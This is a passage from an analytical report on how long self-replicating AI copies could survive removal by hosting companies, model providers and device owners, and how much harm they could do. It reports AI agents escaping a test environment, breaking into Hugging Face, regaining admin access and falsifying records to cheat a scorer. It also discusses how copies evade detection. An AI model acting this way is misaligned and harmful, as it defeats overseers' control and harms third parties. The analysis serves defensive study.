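A copy on a rented server needs an account with a hosting company, and a copy that calls a commercial model needs an account with that model's provider. Either company can stop the copy by closing its account. The removal rate for these copies depends largely on how soon somebody notices the abuse and acts on it.

A cloud company can catch abuse when a customer signs up, while the customer's machines are running, or after an outsider complains. Its staff then investigate and decide whether to suspend the account. Companies publish some figures about these stages, but almost none that follow an abusive account from opening to closure.

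### Checks at sign-up

A new customer usually gives an email address, a phone number and a payment card. The provider can compare these with the details of accounts it has banned, reject stolen cards, and look for signs that a program is filling in the sign-up form. Many providers also restrict new customers' access to GPUs until they have a payment history. These checks can stop bulk sign-ups and some customers who never intend to pay, but not an intruder who takes over an existing account, because the real customer has already passed them.

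Microsoft reported in *Cyber Signals* (April 2025) that it had blocked about 1.6 million automated sign-up attempts an hour over the previous year. The number that got through is unknown. RepliBench found that the models it tested struggled with identity checks, but a person who starts the replication could open the account for an AI agent.

The US government has tried to make identity checks compulsory. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and record their names, addresses, sources of payment, contact details and IP addresses. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department hadn't finished the rule when the administration changed a year later. President Trump then revoked the executive order behind the reporting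 requirement. He didn't revoke the order behind the identity checks, which he had issued in 2021, during his first term. The proposal appears never to have become a final rule.

Such a rule would give investigators a name to pursue when a copy is found on a rented server. It would help little with hijacked accounts, which are registered in the victim's name.

A different US rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). The rule is meant to limit those companies' access to computing power, but it may also lead some data-centre operators to check their large customers more carefully, because they can't comply without knowing who those customers are. A copy that rents a single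 A100 would probably be far too small a customer to attract attention under the rule.

### Monitoring what customers run

A hosting company can see how hard a running machine's processors are working, how much data it sends and where, and what the account holder changes, usually without reading the customer's files. Cryptocurrency mining is fairly easy to recognise because it keeps processors busy all the time and sends its results to a limited number of known services. An AI copy would also keep a GPU busy, but so do many paying customers who run language models. Attempts to break into other machines would be a clearer sign.

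The published figures describe incidents and don't measure how well monitoring works. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) found that intruders entered through flaws in third-party software that customers ran in 44.5% of the Google Cloud incidents it classified for the second half of 2025, up from 2.9% in the first half. Within about 48 hours of one such flaw becoming public, attackers were installing cryptocurrency-mining software on vulnerable machines. A customer who took a week to install the update would have been exposed to these attacks for most of that week.

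Google Cloud also analysed incidents that its response teams investigated across several companies' clouds. Intruders targeted data in 73% of them and hijacked cloud infrastructure to support further attacks in 5%. Hijacking may be more common than that, because companies call in outside investigators for serious breaches and may deal with an unwanted mining program themselves.

### Complaints from outside

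Victims of abuse often notice it before the hosting company does. They can report it to the company, which may ignore the report, pass it to the customer or suspend the server. A replicating agent would probably generate complaints about scanning and attempted break-ins, and perhaps about spam or fraud, though a copy that bothered nobody would not be reported.

The best published data on takedown times by hosting company is several years old. It comes from abuse.ch, a Swiss project that collects reports of web addresses distributing malware, notifies the hosting companies and records when each address goes offline. abuse.ch's *Measuring Reaction Time of Abuse Desks* (2018) gives an average takedown time of just over three days across 38,924 reports. Of more than 600 hosting companies, 16% took less than six hours on average, while the slowest took almost 20 days. Some reports never reached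 anyone because the mailbox was full or a spam filter rejected the message for containing a malicious link.

Four months later, abuse.ch (2019) found that malware addresses stayed active for an average of eight days and ten hours. The averages for most of the large networks had risen sharply.

| Network | Average days to removal, about 1 October 2018 | Average days to removal, January 2019 |
|---|---|---|
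| Criticalcase (Italy) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Unified Layer (US) | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| OVH (France) | 2.3 | 5.9 |
| DigitalOcean (US) | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| Cloudflare (US) | 2.0 | 13.3 |
| Alibaba (China) | 1.6 | About 32 |
| ChinaNet (China) | 1.4 | About 40 |
| China Unicom (China) | 2.3 | About 53 |

Part of the increase probably comes from the method. An address entered the 2018 statistics only after it had gone offline, and some had been online for more than three months by then. Addresses like these raised the averages once they disappeared. Any early measurement of a removal rate has this problem because it misses the slow removals that are still in progress.

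An average of eight days and ten hours corresponds to a removal rate of about 0.12 per day, close to the 0.1 in the earlier worked example. At Unified Layer the rate would be 0.4, and at China Unicom about 0.02. A population spread across all these networks would soon survive mainly on those that are slow to remove it. The figures are only a rough guide to how quickly providers would remove AI copies, because many of the malware addresses were on legitimate websites that criminals had hacked, and cleaning a customer's website can take longer than closing a fraudulent account. Newer figures are hard to find, and abuse.ch's *Statistics* page has since carried a notice that the data are unavailable.

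Companies that manage domain names can also disable the name that leads to a harmful site. The DNS Research Federation's *Abuse Mitigation* tracked about 10,000 reports a day in autumn 2024 and found that these companies had acted on fewer than 10% within 24 hours. It cites earlier research showing that most phishing and malware attacks last no more than a day before the attackers take down the site. Even a response within three days comes after the harm from such attacks. An AI copy may not need a domain name, so disabling names would affect only some copies.

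The *topDNS Report* (2026) from eco, a German internet industry association, counted 920,000 malicious web addresses in January 2026, about 96% of them on just 50 networks. Faster action by a few large companies could therefore remove most of them, but the abuse may move elsewhere. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* found 21,425 botnet command servers in the second half of 2025, 24% more than in the first half, even though the number still active had fallen at nearly all the networks it singled out.

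### What one host did with its complaints

A takedown time shows when a site disappeared but not how the hosting company decided to act. Dutch investigators seized one hosting company's internal records in 2020. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) used them to match 1.3 million complaints over nine years with the warnings the company sent to its customers.

Only 2.6% of complaints led to a warning, or 9.7% excluding copyright complaints. The median delay before a warning was 48 hours. The share of complaints that led to a warning was 46% for child sexual abuse material, 19% for spam, 11% for botnet servers and denial-of-service attacks, 9% for malware, phishing and password-guessing, and 4% for scanning and comment spam. A spreading copy would most likely cause complaints about scanning and break-in attempts, which were among those the company acted on least.

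The company's response also depended on who complained. It acted on 60% of spam reports from Spamhaus, which maintains a widely used list of abusive internet addresses and could block email from the company's whole network. It rarely acted when servers automatically reported attempted break-ins. Bijmans and colleagues interpret this as the company responding to threats to its business, which individual complaints did not pose.

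Even a warning didn't always lead to removal. One customer that resold servers accumulated more than 18,000 complaints about malware, phishing and password-guessing without losing its service. The provider threatened to terminate another reseller because every server in its account was attacking other machines, but continued doing business with it after some negotiation.

This company is far from typical. It had a long-standing reputation for tolerating abuse, and fewer than five people dealt with its customers. Its records are better evidence of how slow removal can be at the worst hosts than of what happens at Amazon or Google.

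### Investigation and suspension

Before suspending an account, a company has to work out whether its customer is the offender or the victim. Closing a hijacked account stops the intruder but may also shut down the customer's business. Companies therefore often ask questions or send a warning first, which gives a copy more time.

Suspending an account stops every machine on it, but not copies hosted by other companies. As Air and colleagues describe it, the machines in Palisade's four-machine chain belonged to three hosting companies, so no single company could have stopped all the copies. The companies would have had to share what they knew to do so.

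The main published measure for intrusions in general is dwell time, and the 10-day median that Air and colleagues used is out of date. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the intrusions its staff investigated in 2025, up from 11 days in 2024. The median was 122 days for espionage cases and for North Koreans who had obtained remote IT jobs under false identities. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives spies lasting access to a network, averaged 393 days.

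If a constant share of intruders were discovered each day, a median dwell time of 14 days would mean that about 5% were discovered daily and that the average stay was 20 days. A population of AI copies removed at that rate would survive if each copy made more than one successor every 20 days. At the espionage median of 122 days, one successor every six months would be enough. These estimates are optimistic about removal, because dwell time ends at discovery and shutting the intruder out takes longer.

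Some short dwell times also reflect the attackers' choices more than the defenders' skill. The victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker in 14% of the cases Mandiant investigated, and in 44% of those involving ransomware. Criminals have to reveal themselves to demand a ransom, but an AI copy whose only goal was to keep running would have no reason to.

Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, describes a growing split between criminal groups that seek immediate impact and espionage groups that try to stay as long as possible. The median time between one group's break-in and its handover of access to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Defenders who take two weeks to discover an intruder have little chance of stopping an attack this fast. But discovering an espionage group after two weeks would still make its stay much shorter than usual.

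### Intrusions nobody found

All these figures leave out intruders that nobody found. Suppose defenders find 40 out of 100 intruders, half of them within 14 days, and never find the other 60. The published median would be 14 days, but defenders would have found only 20 of the 100 by then. Nobody knows what share of real intruders is found, and the published median would be the same if that share were much higher or lower.

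A rising median may therefore mean that intruders are getting better at staying hidden, or that defenders have started to find old intrusions they used to miss. A change in the mix of cases can also raise it. Mandiant attributes the increase from 11 to 14 days largely to the number of espionage and North Korean cases it handled.

It is also hard to tell when a long intrusion began. Many organisations delete their activity logs after 90 days, so by the time they discover a 393-day intrusion, the logs from its start are gone. Among intrusions that somebody eventually noticed, Google Cloud mentions one group that kept its access to a victim for more than two years and another that went undetected for at least 18 months.

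Detection data can show that some intruders survive for a long time, but not the average survival time of all intruders. Researchers could avoid this problem by planting a known number of copies, as in the closed-network test suggested earlier, and counting how many defenders find. They would then know how many the defenders missed.

### Cryptomining in hijacked accounts

The closest observed equivalent to an AI copy in a cloud account is probably a cryptocurrency miner. It runs on somebody else's computers, uses as much processing power as it can get, and the victim pays the bill. Unlike an AI copy, it earns money directly from the computing power it takes.

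In a campaign against customers of Amazon's cloud service, AWS found that cryptocurrency miners were running within 10 minutes of the intruders' first access. Its engineers discovered the campaign when they noticed similar activity in several customers' accounts. The Hacker News (2025) dates the first detection to 2 November 2025, though the first break-in may have happened some time earlier. This method of discovery is encouraging for defenders, because a cloud company can see patterns across thousands of customers that no single customer could recognise. Comparing accounts would work less well against agents that behaved differently in each one.

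Victims pay much more than miners earn. Microsoft reported in 2023 that some customers had incurred charges of more than $300,000. Sysdig, a cloud security company, estimated in 2022 that one group had mined about $8,100 worth of cryptocurrency and cost its victims $430,000, or $53 for every dollar it gained.

The ratio was much lower in a case that went to court. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, Charles Parks defrauded two cloud companies of more than $3.5 million in computing services and mined nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency. He did this as a customer who didn't pay rather than by breaking into somebody else's account. The scheme ran from January to August 2021, according to SecurityWeek. A judge later sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

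According to prosecutors, the companies asked Parks about his unusual usage and unpaid bills during the scheme, but the computing continued. At the $36 a day used earlier for an A100, $3.5 million would pay for running about 400 copies of a small model for eight months. But Parks, as a person, could answer the companies' questions, and an agent without human help might have lost its accounts sooner.

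### Stolen access to AI models

Customers of a commercial model usually receive an API key, a long password that lets their software send requests billed to their account. Anyone who obtains the key can use the model at the customer's expense. Thieves have made a business of this practice, which is known as LLMjacking.

The best-documented group is one Microsoft calls Storm-2139, which sold access to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service using keys that customers had accidentally exposed online. The group sold this access together with tools for bypassing the models' safety restrictions, and buyers used them to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

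Microsoft discovered the misuse in July 2024 and sued ten unnamed people that December. A court allowed it to seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged developers of the tools, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it had identified two more participants in the United States. It also said it had revoked the group's access. Identifying the people behind the operation took months, far longer than it takes to cancel a stolen key.

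Microsoft's announcement didn't state how much the victims lost or the group earned, so the case is of little use for comparing the two. Sysdig calculated in 2024 that a thief who used one victim's account to its limit could run up more than $46,000 a day in model charges. This is a theoretical maximum, and nobody is known to have received such a bill. It would pay for about 1,500 agents at the $30 a day each estimated earlier. One stolen account could support a large population for a short time, until the customer saw the bill or the provider noticed the traffic.

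### The model provider as a second point of removal

An agent that uses a commercial model can lose either its server or its access to the model. If hosting companies removed 5% of such agents a day and the model's provider independently cut off another 5%, the combined rate would be about 10% a day, and the average agent would last about 10 days instead of 20.

The model's provider also has better evidence than a hosting company, which sees a busy server. The model's provider receives the requests themselves, including any in which an agent plans to break into a machine or copy itself.

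Detection and removal still take time. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believed was backed by the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them. The misuse lasted longer than ten days because it began before Anthropic detected it. Few similar timelines are public, and providers choose which cases to describe.

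A copy that runs downloaded weights has no such account. The model's developer can remove the weights from public websites, but that only prevents new downloads there. The table shows who can still stop each kind of copy.

| Copy | Who can stop the machine | Who can cut off the model |
|---|---|---|
| Rented server, commercial model | Hosting company | Model provider |
| Rented server, downloaded weights | Hosting company | Nobody |
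| Hijacked company server, downloaded weights | The company that owns or hosts it | Nobody |
| Household device, downloaded weights | Owner, and sometimes the manufacturer | Nobody |

An agent that moved from the top row to the second would need a server with a suitable GPU and would probably become less capable.

### Devices without a cloud provider

No hosting company monitors a television box or a home router. The owner can unplug it, but first has to know that something is wrong. The manufacturer can send an update if it still supports the device, but many cheap boxes come from companies that don't. The internet provider can't remove software from a customer's device, but it can see some of the traffic, warn the customer, and cut off the connection.

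Warnings alone seem to achieve little. Conficker disappeared no faster in countries whose internet providers were supposed to warn infected customers. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on 220 customers of an internet provider who had devices infected with Mirai. The provider emailed some customers, restricted others' connections to a page that explained the problem, and did not notify a control group. Email made no measurable difference, which may explain the Conficker result. Among the customers with restricted connections, 92% of infections were gone within 14 days, equivalent to a removal rate of about 0.18 per day.

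That is more than a hundred times Conficker's rate of decline, so removal from household devices can be faster. But Mirai was unusually easy to remove because restarting a device cleared it. Between 58% and 74% of infections disappeared even where nobody had told the customer. An AI copy with several gigabytes of weights would most likely keep them in permanent storage, where they would survive a restart. Restricting the device's connection would still keep the copy from spreading or attacking anyone over the internet, even if the owner never deleted it.

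## How much damage a surviving copy can do

A copy that escapes removal may still be harmless. The damage it can do depends on how capable its model is, which systems it can reach, how many copies can work together, and whether it can do the same damage more than once.

### What sets harm capacity

Cheap hardware usually means a weaker and slower model, and speed can matter as much as skill when a task takes millions of tokens.

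The same model can do very different amounts of damage on different machines. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) considers a harmful instruction hidden in many agents at once. However widely the instruction has spread, an agent can't delete protected data without permission to change it, but it may pass the instruction to an agent that has that permission. If that agent can also alter the backups, the loss may be permanent. The number of affected agents is therefore a poor measure of the expected damage. The analysis is theoretical, and Matsuoka found no public record of the full scenario happening.

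How much damage extra copies add depends on the task. Flooding a website with traffic takes little skill, and 1,000 similar devices can send about 1,000 times as much traffic as one. But extra copies help with breaking into a well-defended company only if each has some chance of success. If 100 copies each have an independent 1% chance, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. The true figure is probably lower, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

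Fraud can continue for as long as a copy runs, but a population that destroys databases has to keep finding new victims. Among the most severe harms, Grey and Segerie distinguish catastrophes, which affect roughly a tenth of humanity or more but allow recovery, from existential harms, which do not allow recovery. If a single act caused an existential harm, it would make little difference how long the copy ran afterwards.

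### What the strongest models can do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for practising attack and defence. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that represented a small, weakly defended company. In December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest range so far.

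Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building and securing it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weakness in earlier ranges for the models to find, but it didn't plant one in this range. The models started with a connection to the network and no login details, and had to take administrative control of the research division's systems.

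Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI said the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models' cyber capability.

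In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) describes several conditions that made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and a Windows security feature, and the systems lacked recent updates. Automatic protection was running, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. An error in the network's router also gave the models a better start than AISI had intended. Unlike most companies' networks, this one was small and had no real users or cloud services. However, AISI thinks a larger budget, better software around the models or human guidance could improve the models' results.

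The test had no active defenders, so it provides no evidence about how long the models could have stayed in the network. But a copy doesn't have to survive long to carry out a fast attack. At a removal rate of 0.1 per day, a copy has a 94% chance of surviving for 15.4 hours, the length of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. Even at 0.5 per day, the chance is 73%.

A model's ability to attack can also improve without a matching improvement in its ability to hide. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on short tasks. Average success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% for Sol to 100% for Astra, while success at evading detection went from 51% to 52%. This is only one pair of models, but it is direct evidence that harm capacity and persistence need separate measurements. Irregular also found no successful attacks on fully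 hardened targets, so the Zero Energy result may not extend to the best-protected organisations.

Many real organisations are easier to break into than Zero Energy. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. In AISI's own tests, OpenAI and Anthropic models carried out "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and disabled some safeguards. These incidents show that models can reach real victims, but not the extent of the damage.

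### What a copy can carry with it

An agent can use the Astra models only through an OpenAI account, normally with the safeguards on. Unless somebody steals the Astra weights, a copy that runs its own model has to use an open-weight one.

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the leading models. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, on an index that combines many benchmarks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

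The gap seems to be wider for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index. In July, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Its July analysis found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks, but on long tasks it did only as well as Opus 4.5, which is three months older. The long tasks are closer to what an uncontrolled copy would have to do. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also judged GLM-5.2 well below the strongest closed American models.

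The gap between open-weight and closed models has since stayed about the same as both have advanced. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Kimi model, whose weights Moonshot had published in November, matched a closed model from June on three new ranges. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

A few months can make a large difference, since only eight months separate the first success against a weakly defended network from the success against Zero Energy. The leading open-weight models also need far more hardware than a household device has, so the gap is wider for the copies that are cheapest to run.

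| Where the copy runs | Example | Evidence of ability |
|---|---|---|
| 15 television boxes | Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | Writes 0.39 tokens a second; small models in Zhou and Freeman's tests could not complete the copying cycle |
| One data-centre GPU | Qwen3.6-27B | Copied itself in 33% of the runs it did not refuse, against deliberately weak servers |
| Several data-centre GPUs | GLM-5.2 | Four to seven months behind the leading models on hacking |
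| OpenAI's servers | GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs |

Television boxes would be too slow for some attacks even if they could run a much better model. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If the model wrote a tenth of those tokens and read the rest, the 15 boxes would need about seven months for the writing alone. A copy would have about a 75% chance of lasting that long if its removal rate matched Conficker's rate of decline, but almost no chance if the rate were 0.1 per day.

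A copy doesn't need to run on a leading model to do damage. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, which it attributes partly to cheap, capable open models. None of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Because people carried out these attacks, the attacks are evidence of what open models can do, but not of what uncontrolled copies would do.

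### How damage affects removal

A destructive copy will often be removed sooner than a quiet one, but how much sooner depends on who suffers the damage and whether they can trace it to the copy.

A copy that runs up a cloud bill harms the account holder, who can close the account. If a copy on a television box attacks a website, the box's owner may notice nothing, and the website's owner cannot unplug the box. The damage may then do little to get individual copies removed, although a large enough attack may lead the police to act against the whole botnet, as they did with Kimwolf.

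Serious damage can also be hard to see. Spies who copy a company's designs may cost it a great deal without breaking anything, and their intrusions usually go undiscovered far longer than others. A population of AI copies could therefore be doing harm even if nobody has noticed it.

### The comparison with disease

Biologists have studied a similar trade-off in parasites. Virulence is the harm a parasite does to its host. A parasite that multiplies quickly may infect more new hosts per day, but it may also kill its current host sooner and so have less time to spread. The ecologists Roy Anderson and Robert May set out the mathematics in 1982. In the terms of the population model, both the copying rate and the removal rate depend on the damage h that a copy does per day:

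R(h) = b(h) / d(h)

If doing damage raises a copy's removal rate without helping it spread, the least harmful copies have the highest reproduction number (R). If damage also helps a copy spread, for example because stolen money pays for new servers, a moderate amount of damage may produce the highest R.

The myxoma virus, which Australia released in 1950 to control rabbits, is the classic case of a virus evolving to become less deadly. The original strain killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years, somewhat milder strains had become more common because their hosts lived longer, which gave mosquitoes more time to spread the virus. These strains still killed most infected rabbits, so selection for transmission did not make the disease harmless.

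The table applies the same idea to three invented types of AI copy.

| Type | Damage per copy per day | Copying rate per day | Removal rate per day | Reproduction number | Average damage in a copy's lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | $0 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.8 | $0 |
| Moderate | $50 | 0.09 | 0.075 | 1.2 | $667 |
| Aggressive | $400 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.68 | $1,600 |

An aggressive copy does the most damage in its lifetime, but its population dies out. Starting from 100 copies, the aggressive population would do about $500,000 of damage in total. The moderate population would pass that figure after about two months and continue growing. Defenders concerned about the long run would prioritize the wrong threat if they ranked threats by damage per copy.

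These rates are assumptions, and measurements of how damage affects malware's removal rate are hard to find. Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied epidemic equations to computer viruses in 1991, but their model did not link damage to removal.

The comparison with disease fails in several ways. A parasite's harm to its host often comes from the same growth that lets it spread, whereas software can copy itself without damaging anything. An AI copy could also remain quiet for months and then do all its damage in an hour, so removing copies faster in response would come too late. A dead rabbit doesn't help other rabbits resist the virus, but an investigator who examines one infected machine may find a way to remove every copy.

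Unlike a virus, which changes through random mutations, an AI agent can write down what worked and pass it on to its copies. In Zhou and Freeman's experiment, such notes made later copies more successful at a setup task. An AI population could therefore adapt much faster than a virus, although the notes might also pass on mistakes.

### Whether time makes copies dangerous

The opposing argument is that a harmless population of copies becomes dangerous if it survives long enough. The copies might switch to a stronger model, accumulate money and machines, or become harder to remove as the easily found ones disappear.

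Switching to a better model is the quickest of these routes. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in hacking ability, one should match it between about March and June 2027. A surviving copy could then download a model with abilities that today exist only on a company's servers, and the model's developer could not enforce any safeguards on it.

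A population has to last until a better model is available to benefit from it. With a copying rate of 0.08 per day and a removal rate of 0.1, 100 copies would shrink to an expected 9 after four months and 1 or 2 after seven. With a copying rate of 0.12 and the same removal rate, they would grow to about 1,100 and 6,700, if enough suitable machines were available. Somebody could release a new population with the better model, but a surviving one would already have machines, perhaps some savings, and notes on what had worked.

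Selection could make the surviving copies harder to remove, even if no copy plans it. Suppose 1% of copies have a removal rate of 0.08 per day instead of 0.1, replicate at the same rate as the rest, and pass this advantage to their successors. After about 230 days, half the population would have the advantage. If the lower rate were 0.05, this would take about 92 days.

Selection favours whatever helps copies survive and spread. It favours damage only when it helps them do so, so a population could become both harder to remove and less harmful per day. Changes can also make copies worse, and many lines would die out before a useful change appeared. The argument for later harm is therefore stronger when it relies on better models than when it relies on selection alone.

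A surviving copy can download new weights for free, but stronger models cost more to run, and a copy on a single GPU can't use a model that needs dozens of them. This limits which copies can upgrade, though it may only delay the others, because models that run on consumer GPUs are improving too. A copy with that hardware could become more capable without spending more. Copies on less powerful devices, such as television boxes, may fall further behind.

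Another reply is that defenders also improve. The head of the NCSC said at the launch of its annual report in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. A copy left unchanged for a year would find fewer of its original targets open, so its harm capacity could fall as it aged.

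Defenders' progress is uneven, however. Three weeks after launching that report, the NCSC announced the rise in AI-assisted attacks. Dave Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, had argued in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. Fixes also protect only the machines that receive them. Lee's experiment exploited a delay before an update arrived, and many cheap television boxes never receive updates.

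The two replies are convincing for copies that can't change their model or hardware. They are much weaker for a growing population on rented or hijacked GPUs, which could use each new open-weight release. No one yet knows whether such a population can exist for months outside a laboratory.

### Evidence that would help to decide

The removal rate could fall even if copies were not adapting, because defenders tend to remove the most exposed copies first. Researchers could test for adaptation by placing original copies and later descendants on a closed network with the same hardware and defenders. If the descendants lasted longer, they would have inherited some advantage. If both groups lasted equally long, the earlier fall in the removal rate would probably have come from the loss of exposed copies.

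A longer trial could make a newer open-weight model available halfway through, while defenders updated their systems as usual. If copies adopted the model without help and then succeeded against targets that had stopped them before, the case that surviving copies could do harm later would be stronger. It would be weaker if most copies lacked the hardware to run the model, or if the updated defences cancelled the gain.

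Investigators could learn how damage affects removal by recording what each infection did, whom it harmed and how long it lasted. If more damaging infections ended sooner on similar machines, that would support the comparison with disease. But if only damage to the machine's owner shortened an infection, copies that harmed outsiders could be both persistent and destructive, and defenders could not count on the damage to expose them.

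## Which threat models need persistence, harm or both

AI copies could cause harm by several routes, and a defence that blocks one may do little against another. Copies that carry out a single destructive attack need to survive only long enough to finish it. A population of copies that takes over computing power has to persist, but each copy can be nearly harmless. Crime that continues for months requires both persistence and the capacity for harm. The AI incidents of 2026 allow a first check on these requirements, because agents entered real systems and investigators later published what the agents had done.

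### Breaking in, breaking out and escaping

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates four kinds of event that people often confuse. Breaking in means getting into somebody else's computer without permission. Breaking out means leaving the closed environment in which an operator runs the AI system. In a full escape, the system would keep running somewhere its developer doesn't control. In insider infiltration, the system would stay inside an organisation and work against it. Sourbut wrote in October 2026 that AI systems had already broken in and broken out, but that full escape and insider infiltration were still hypothetical.

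An agent that breaks out and takes over the machine where its commands run usually still doesn't have its model's weights, because AI companies commonly run the model on separate servers. Companies also limit how much data can leave their servers. According to *But have the weights left the server*, stealing the weights is therefore much harder than leaving a sandbox, a closed test environment. If a company let out 50 gigabytes a day, moving the 5,000 gigabytes estimated earlier for a very large model would take 100 days. At a removal rate of 0.05 per day, fewer than 1% of attempts would last that long.

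### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI was testing how well two models, one of them an unreleased research model, could exploit software flaws, and it had switched off their usual safeguards. OpenAI reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They left one another messages on an internal service, used it to reach the internet on 8 July, and then broke into Hugging Face to look for anything that would help them pass.

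Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board and about 700 that joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, formerly ARC Evals. OpenAI's own test had launched the agents, so they correspond to arrivals from outside in the population model, and the counts are not evidence of a copying rate.

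The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took login details, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They went from one server to administrative control over several groups of linked servers in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. The company had to rebuild the affected servers and replace the stolen login details.

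Scientific American described the disclosed damage as limited. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Both descriptions can be right, since agents can show alarming abilities without doing much damage.

The intrusion lasted about four and a half days. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the first action to 9 July and the last to 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access. But many of the agents' runs had already ended on 12 July, according to Wijk and colleagues. A removal rate calculated from the fall in activity would therefore overstate the defenders' effect.

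The AI models ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, and only small control programs ran at Hugging Face. But some of the access the agents had gained at OpenAI still worked after they stopped. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found digital keys left over from the earlier activity and regained administrative control of the internal service. Alerts that day led OpenAI to conclude on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

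An earlier clean-up had also failed to last. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over the same internal service. It took the service offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. A day later, new agents were misusing the service again, and they soon found a different flaw. Emotet returned because people rebuilt it, whereas OpenAI unintentionally supplied the new agents itself.

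Shutting down the models also took time. OpenAI reported that it had stopped all work with the research model's family by 23 July, then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July. If a company needs nine days to do this on machines it controls, removing models from machines at many companies would probably take longer.

The agents also used a form of concealment. They wrongly expected an automated scorer to read their records, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the records they evaluated. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to mislead human reviewers. A population of agents that did try to mislead people could be harder to find, so the ability to conceal matters for persistence, even though these agents used it only to cheat on a test.

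### Medicare and the four Claude incidents

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the government did not learn of the breach until September and that the prime minister considered its direct effects minor. It is unclear how long the agent had access, but there is no report that a copy of it kept running.

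In *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, Higgins (2026) objects to calling such agents rogue, because OpenAI does not appear to have barred them from outside servers. If he is right, the agent broke into an outside server without first having to escape containment.

Open connections also contributed to the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. Claude models were doing hacking exercises whose instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

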